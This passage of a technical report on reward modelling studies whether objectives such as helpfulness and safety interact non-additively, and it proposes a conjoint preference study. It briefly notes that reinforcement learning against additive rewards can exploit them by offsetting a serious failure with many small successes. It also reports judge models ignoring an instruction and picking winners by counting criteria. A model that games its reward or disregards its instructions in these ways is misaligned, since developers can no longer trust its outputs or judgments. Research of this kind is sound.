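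An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has the same limitation. It reads the whole response and can learn from people's choices that helpfulness is worth little without safety, but it outputs only one number. Its training data don't separate the objectives either. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on each criterion determine which response has the higher rubric score, but a preference between two responses does not reveal which criteria each one satisfied.

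A developer could calculate $D$ from such a model's ratings of four constructed responses. This would measure an interaction in the reward model, which might have learned it from people's preferences or from other patterns in its training data.

### No capacity fitted to preferences about AI responses

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a capacity to preferences over language-model outputs. The closest applications of decision analysis to these outputs use the analytic hierarchy process, which derives a weight for each criterion from judgements about which criteria are more important. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses it to help language models judge responses, and *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) uses it to combine scores for texts. Both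 assign weights only to individual criteria, not to sets of criteria.

The nearest use of learned Choquet integrals is in image recognition. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) starts with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description such as "tail" or "muzzle". Its network combines these scores with 2-additive Choquet integrals, written in the same form as in the network of Bresson and colleagues. The interaction between two descriptions is the weight on their minimum minus the weight on their maximum. The first layer produces eight combined scores, and a second layer uses them to choose the image's class.

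Of the methods compared, CHOQOLATE was the most accurate on two of four data sets and the second most accurate on the other two. On the largest data set, with 226 descriptions and 200 species of birds, each of the eight first-layer integrals has 51,076 weights. Computing power therefore does not prevent developers from using such layers in a reward model with 10 or 20 objectives.

But the network learned from the correct classes of images, so its interactions show which combinations of features help to tell a cat from a car. These interactions mostly reflect the overlap between CLIP's scores. For a single layer, Kazmierczak and colleagues prove that a weight changes during training at a rate proportional to its current size, so a weight that becomes small almost stops changing. This keeps the network simple, but it also means that an interaction near zero could be a product of the training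 method.

### For and against adding objectives up

Additive rewards are easier to inspect. Li and colleagues argue that a single layer of weights shows how much each safety rule counts, while a gating network hides this. Fan and colleagues' result weakens the argument somewhat, because the weights are reliable only if the judge scores all criteria with similar strength.

Additive rewards are also easy to adjust. In Williams's experiment, a regression on human preferences gave avoiding sycophancy a negative weight, meaning people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer who thinks this is a flaw in the data can set the weight to zero without collecting new feedback. The adjustment is most useful after responses have been generated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that a model trained strongly on one set of weights can do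 worse under another set than a system that generates several responses and then uses the new weights to choose among them.

Optimisation is cheaper too. If developers have already trained a separate model for each objective, they can obtain the best model for a weighted sum by multiplying the separate models' probabilities for each response, after raising each one to the power of its objective's weight:

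$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

This shortcut fails for other power means, so Xiong and Singh handle these by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. A weighted sum also needs less data and does not require the scores to share a common scale.

The main argument against sums is that they let a model make up for a serious failure with many small successes. This matters more in training than in prediction. A reward model may rank ordinary responses well because few of them combine a serious failure with many small successes, but reinforcement learning searches for the highest-reward response, including kinds that people rarely wrote or compared. The collapse in medical appropriateness is the clearest evidence that this can happen, and the recovery after the same criteria were grouped shows that the sum was partly responsible.

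That evidence does not establish how people value combinations of criteria. A non-additive reward can be useful because it is harder to exploit, even if users' values are additive. A product or a gate may also exaggerate a real interaction, which may be why hard gates did worse than a plain sum in the experiment by Lv and colleagues. Developers who know only that two criteria are complements could make the same mistake, because they know the sign of the interaction but not its strength.

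## What preference data would let a reward model estimate interactions

To estimate how strongly two objectives interact, developers need to know which of two responses people prefer and how each response scores on each objective. They cannot tell from the overall choice alone which objectives drove it, or from the scores alone how people combine them. Some public data sets contain both choices and scores, but they were not designed to measure interactions.

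### What existing data sets contain

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness serves as the overall rating, so the original data contain no separate choice between the two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct choices with written reasons. The next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains choices and reasons from three to five people per comparison, but no scores for individual objectives.

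For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback contains 255,864 responses. Later projects, including *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), use the same four aspects with other judge models. *Apertus 1.5* is a report on a family of open language models. The Apertus team had 24 models answer every prompt, which gave about 6.2 million responses.

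Two other data sets, MultiPref and HUMAINE, record which response is better on each objective. In MultiPref, four people judge each comparison (*ResponseRank*, 2025). HUMAINE's four criteria cover task performance, style, interaction, and trust and safety. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analyses both data sets.

| Data set | Size | Who scored | Objectives and scale | Overall choice |
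|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 responses | At least 3 people each | 5, from 0 to 4 | Added later |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 annotators | None | None | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses | GPT-4 | 4, from 1 to 5 | Average of the scores |
| Apertus 1.5 | 6.2 million responses | A judge model | 4, from 1 to 5 | Average of the scores |
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | 4 people each | 3, better or worse | Yes |
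| HUMAINE | 51,469 comparisons | People | 4, better or worse | Yes |

The two largest datasets cannot be used to detect interactions in people's values. In both, the preferred response is the one with the higher average score across the four aspects, so a capacity fitted to these preferences would give the aspects equal weights and no interactions, regardless of what people value.

MultiPref and HUMAINE contain real overall choices but no levels, meaning they don't record how good each response is on each criterion. Suppose an annotator reports that response A is more helpful than response B and that the two are equally safe. To estimate an interaction, we need to know whether both are safe or both are dangerous, which the data don't record. In HUMAINE's later release, 78% of comparisons also involve no trade-off, because one response is at least as good on every criterion and better on at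 least one. Excluding ties, people chose the worse response in only 0.9% of these cases, so there are few reversals from which to measure differences in value.

Pan and colleagues checked whether additive weights could fit individual MultiPref annotators. Using up to four earlier trade-offs from each of 80 people, they found two people whom no weights could fit. Using up to eight, they found four. This is weak evidence for additivity, because the first test used only 180 trade-offs in total, and one or two comparisons rarely contradict any model.

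HelpSteer2 with the added preferences is therefore the most useful of these datasets for studying interactions, because it has both scores for each attribute and separate human choices between responses. Its main weakness is that the scores are positively correlated.

### Why correlated scores leave interactions undetermined

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. If we treat helpfulness as the overall rating, correctness alone accounts for 89% of its variance, which leaves 11% for the other three objectives, every interaction and random error. In the Apertus data, the correlations among the four aspects are between 0.84 and 0.92.

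In a 2-additive Choquet integral, an interaction changes a response's value in proportion to the gap between the two scores. Highly correlated scores have small gaps. If two scores follow a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the variance of the gap is proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The size of the gap is then uncorrelated with either score, so the number of comparisons needed to estimate an interaction of a given size is roughly proportional to

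$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

| Correlation | Example | Comparisons needed, relative to uncorrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores varied independently | 1 |
| 0.838 | Apertus, least correlated pair | 6 |
| 0.916 | Apertus, most correlated pair | 12 |
| 0.943 | HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness | 18 |

Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, so these multiples are approximate. The published spreads imply that helpfulness and correctness typically differ by about 0.35 points out of 4 in HelpSteer2, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interaction of 0.3 would then change a response's value by about 0.013. Even for a judge with a sensitivity of 10, that would raise a win rate only from 50% to 53%.

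The choice of pairs can make this worse. For each prompt, the Apertus team paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. About 87% of the chosen responses average at least 4.9 out of 5, and about 97% of the rejected ones average less than 2. An average of 4.9 leaves no room for a low score on any aspect, so most pairs compare a response that is excellent on every aspect with one that is bad on every aspect. Every capacity gives the first a value near 1 and the second a value near 0. The pairs therefore carry almost no information about the weights. They may still be good for training, since a large difference in quality gives a clear signal.

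### People who weigh objectives differently

Pooling annotators can produce a false interaction even when the scores are perfect. In the earlier example, half the annotators care only about help and half only about safety. Every annotator is additive, but a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives an interaction of 0.47. This interaction comes entirely from the pair in which both objectives change. An additive model would fit the pooled win rate of 74% for every pair that differs on one objective, but it would predict that an answer with both qualities beats a neutral one 89% of the time, while the pooled rate is 98%.

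This holds for any mixture of people with additive preferences. For each of them, adding safety changes the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the response is helpful, so the pooled win rates must also match. If the pooled rates differ, some people's preferences are not additive. But the difference can have the opposite sign from the average interaction. Suppose that adding safety to an unhelpful response gives one person log-odds of 4 and another log-odds of 1, while adding it to a helpful response gives them 8 and 0. Their average interaction is +1.5, yet the pooled win rate falls from 86% to 75%, because the first person's win rate was already close to 100% and could barely rise.

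*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry annotators, and that anonymous comparisons do not determine how a group would rank responses by their average reward. Linking even two answers to the same person helps, because it shows how much people vary. In the example, 49% of annotators would choose help alone over neutral in one comparison and safety alone over neutral in another. If every annotator had the same 74% chance of rejecting neutral in each comparison, 55% would make both choices.

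*Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators clearly disagree about which response is better in 24% of HelpSteer2 examples. One case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows that people can disagree overall even when they largely agree on how the responses compare on individual qualities. Seven people judged the same two responses. All seven found the first warmer and the second more direct, and six found the first more persuasive, with one undecided, but they split four to three on which was better overall.

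Several methods can distinguish between annotators. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns a set of features from everyone's choices, then fits personal weights to them. When people answer too few questions for that, the method sorts them into clusters and fits one reward model per cluster. The features would have to include combinations of objectives for this approach to estimate interactions. *RE-PO* (2025) uses MultiPref's annotator identifiers to estimate how reliable each of 227 people is. This gives less weight to noisy annotators, but someone with unusual values can also look unreliable.

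All these methods need to know which answers came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) get around the problem by asking two people a more informative question, which is what number would make two options equally good. For example, if an electric car with a range of 200 kilometres costs €30,000, what price would make a car with a range of 400 kilometres just as attractive? The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, with no record of who gave which.

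Each person's value functions consist of straight segments with known end points. The method works as follows:

1. Ask a question that stays within one segment of each objective. The answers give both people's rates of exchange between the objectives, but not which rate belongs to whom.
2. Ask a question that crosses into a neighbouring segment. The answers depend on the rates on both sides of the boundary, which shows which rates belong to the same person.
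3. Repeat this along both scales, then for the other objectives.

Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions is enough to identify two people's value functions without recording who gave which answer, provided that both people answer every question without error and both functions are additive. The result does not apply to ordinary choices between responses or to interactions. Recording who made each choice is much easier than meeting these conditions.

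### Errors in the scores

A rater may let one quality affect the score for another, which psychologists call a halo effect. The original judge gives help a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for the interaction. Suppose a model scores the responses and gives a fully helpful but unsafe one only 0.5 on help because it is unsafe. The response is still worth 0.3 to the judge, so the analyst calculates a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for help. The help and safety weights now add up to 1, and the analyst finds no interaction because the help scores already include its effect.

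Halo effects can also make an additive judge appear to have an interaction. If the judge weights each objective at 0.5, the same scoring error doubles the estimated weight on help to 1 and produces an interaction of −0.5, so the objectives look like substitutes. If the model instead gives a safe but useless response 0.3 on help, the analyst estimates a weight of 0.29 on safety and an interaction of 0.21 for the same judge, so the objectives look like complements.

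Human scores probably contain halo effects too. In HelpSteer2, annotators agree at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, on a measure that behaves much like a correlation. Averaging three annotators raises each score's reliability to about 0.92. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the scores could not correlate above 0.92, but they correlate at 0.94. The same people scored both objectives, so a person who was too generous on one may also have been too generous on the other.

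Pan and colleagues show that other people's scores predict an annotator's choices much less accurately than the annotator's own scores do. They predicted that a MultiPref annotator would choose the response that scored at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. With the annotator's own scores, the prediction was wrong for 0.6% of 2,707 choices. With the average of the other annotators' scores for the same responses, it was wrong for 28.8%. People may see the responses differently. They may also decide which response they like and then score the objectives to match, in which case the near-perfect agreement between their scores and choices is weak evidence of how they combine objectives.

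Judge models have further weaknesses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score the same responses ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that response. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which hides differences between good responses. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

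*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that models show stronger halo effects than people. Differences in strictness were larger, spanning 219 points on a 0-to-1,000 scale, and changing a model's version shifted its strictness by up to 133 points. A judge that is too strict on safety but not on helpfulness can change which of the two scores is lower, and the Choquet integral depends on that order.

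One remedy is to score each objective separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main procedure. Another is to compare responses on one objective at a time. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects about 30 such judgments per option, repeats each with the order reversed, keeps only the consistent ones and fits a Bradley–Terry model to get scores. This reduces drift, but each objective's scores have their own zero point and unit. The analyst would still need reference responses whose levels match to compare help with safety.

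### What satisfied-or-not rubrics can support

Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria avoid part of the scale problem. A criterion with only two levels has no curve to estimate, so an additive model with rescaled scores is the same as an ordinary additive one. If people's choices show that the effect of satisfying one criterion depends on whether another is satisfied, neither model can fit them. A reward model can also estimate the size of the interaction from repeated choices, if its link function is right.

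Such rubrics still cannot distinguish the Choquet integral from the multilinear model, and they can also hide differences between responses. If a vague warning and a detailed one both satisfy "gives a safety warning", an edit that improves the warning will affect people's choices without changing the recorded score.

Existing rubric data also lack overall human choices. PointRubric, a data set from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, has 25,008 yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o, but its overall score is defined as a weighted sum. In a human audit of 600 labels, weighted agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9%, and most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as clarity. If errors were independent at that rate, both labels for a pair of criteria would be right only about 83% of the time.

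Many criteria are also redundant. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two criteria at random from the rubrics in their training data, and the resulting reward model's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. Criteria that nearly always agree are as uninformative about interactions as highly correlated scores.

The missing overall choices have to come from people, because a judge model's choices may reflect its own habits. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models exact yes-or-no results on five criteria and told them not to pick a winner when each response was better on at least one. The models picked one anyway in 9% to 81% of such cases. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response after the order was reversed, it chose the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions forbade majority voting. A capacity fitted to these choices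 would tend to show equal weights and no interactions, and would describe the models' counting rather than anyone's values. Models that reasoned before answering almost always obeyed the rule, but this meant withholding the overall choices that developers need.

### A study of five objectives

The following design is this report's own, derived from the results above, and no published study has carried it out. It borrows from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that randomising the attributes jointly lets researchers estimate their effects. Joint randomisation also removes the correlations between objectives that weaken existing data.

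The five objectives are completeness, accuracy, safety, clarity and courtesy, because an editor can change each of them with little effect on the others. Each has three levels. For a question about removing mould from a bathroom wall, they might be:

| Objective | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Omits three useful steps | Omits one | Omits none |
| Accuracy | Two factual errors | One | None |
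| Safety | No warnings | One of two needed warnings | Both warnings |
| Clarity | Steps out of order, long sentences | Steps in order, long sentences | Steps in order, short sentences |
| Courtesy | Curt | Neutral | Friendly |

Researchers prepare 20 versions of a response to each of 120 prompts, keeping the versions similar in length. Three people outside the main study score every version on one objective at a time, using reference responses for each level. The researchers replace any edit that noticeably changes how the response scores on an objective other than the intended one.

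Two hundred people each make 80 comparisons over several sessions, and the researchers record who made each choice. They also randomize the order of the two responses, because people may favor the one they see first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study of public views on AI regulation, people chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time.

| Type of comparison | Per person | Total |
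|---|---|---|
| One objective goes from low to high, the others are shared and either low or high | 40 | 8,000 |
| One objective moves by one step, the others are shared and at any level | 20 | 4,000 |
| Trade-off between two objectives, with a third shared and either low or high | 12 | 2,400 |
| Repeats of earlier comparisons after at least three days | 8 | 1,600 |

The first type of comparison uses the earlier test of whether an improvement in one objective matters more when another is high. Only one objective changes at a time, so pooling people who each have additive preferences cannot create a false interaction. These comparisons give about two thirds as much information about interactions as comparisons that change two or three objectives, but they are easier to judge.

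The second type shows whether the two steps on an objective are equally valuable. The third tests for reversals like the dean's. For example, people may prefer the clearer of two responses when both are safe but the more courteous one when both are unsafe. In a 2-additive model, the shift in log-odds between these two cases is proportional to the difference between the safety-clarity interaction and the safety-courtesy interaction.

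A single reversal is weak evidence, because people also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised responses, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two answers independent, people would have had an 80% chance of choosing the response they generally favoured, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.4. The repeated comparisons in the new study show how many reversals to expect by chance.

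### Sample size and cost

Suppose the five objectives are equally important and people have a sensitivity of 5. Raising one objective from low to high then changes the log-odds by 1 on average, a little less than in the study of personalised responses. An interaction of 0.08 with another objective makes this change 0.8 when the other objective is low and 1.2 when it is high. That is a strong interaction for five objectives, since the ten interactions in a 2-additive capacity cannot average more than 0.1 in size.

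Every comparison of the first type provides information about four interactions, because the levels of the other four objectives vary independently. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 2,500 comparisons would detect a difference of 0.4 in log-odds for any one pair of objectives with 80% power at the 5% level. Testing all ten pairs requires a stricter level of 0.5%, which raises the number to about 4,300.

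These figures assume that everyone has the same interactions. If people's interactions vary with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, 8,000 comparisons from 200 people give about 82% power. Variation between prompts would reduce power further, so a pilot study should measure that variation first. The main study would estimate the group's average interactions and how much people differ, but not any one person's, because with 40 comparisons per person the standard error for an individual would be about 1.1 in log-odds, nearly three times the size of the effect.

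Participants in the study of personalised responses were paid $14 an hour, and each made about a dozen judgments in roughly half an hour. At two minutes per comparison, the 16,000 comparisons here would take 533 hours and cost about $7,500. The 2,400 responses also need 36,000 scores, which at half a minute each would add 300 hours and $4,200. The total is about $11,700, before platform fees and the cost of writing and checking the edits.

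### Choosing between the models

The researchers set aside all comparisons for 24 of the 120 prompts, fit three models to the rest, and test the models' predictions on the comparisons they set aside. The rescaled additive and 2-additive models both let the middle level of each objective take any value between low and high. Both can therefore represent diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone do not give the 2-additive model an advantage.

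| Model | Numbers to fit | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | An improvement has the same effect whatever the other levels are, and both steps on a scale have the same effect |
| Rescaled additive | 10 | An improvement has the same effect whatever the other levels are, but the two steps on a scale differ |
| 2-additive | 20 | The effect of an improvement depends on another objective's level, and held-out predictions beat those of the rescaled additive model |

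Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing the three models because, when only one objective differs, they all predict that the better response wins and so have the same accuracy. Average log loss can distinguish them because it also depends on the predicted probabilities. But if only one pair of objectives has an interaction of 0.08, the correct model reduces the loss by only about 0.002 on comparisons of the first type, which is too little to detect reliably with 2,880 held-out judgments. The direct test for each pair is more sensitive, while the held-out test is better for showing whether interactions matter overall.

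If people take less care when both responses are poor, additive objectives can look complementary, which would wrongly favour the 2-additive model. A fourth model can test this explanation by keeping values additive but letting sensitivity depend on how many of the shared objectives are high. The 2-additive model should also outperform this fourth model.

The same level may be more acceptable on one objective than on another. A response with no safety warnings may be much less acceptable than a curt one, although both count as "low". If the 2-additive model is right, such a mismatch shrinks the measured interaction but cannot reverse its sign, because the interaction's measured size is proportional to the overlap between the two objectives' ranges on the common scale. If the ranges do not overlap, the measured interaction is zero, and the researchers would have to edit the responses over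 a wider range. If the effect of an improvement depends on other objectives but the 2-additive model predicts no better than the rescaled additive one, the Choquet formula may be wrong, or three or more objectives may interact jointly.

A final test would apply the fitted models to pairs of unedited responses, such as those in HelpSteer2. The models would probably agree on most of these pairs, because the scores for different objectives rise and fall together. The researchers should therefore concentrate on the few responses that are very good in one respect and bad in another.
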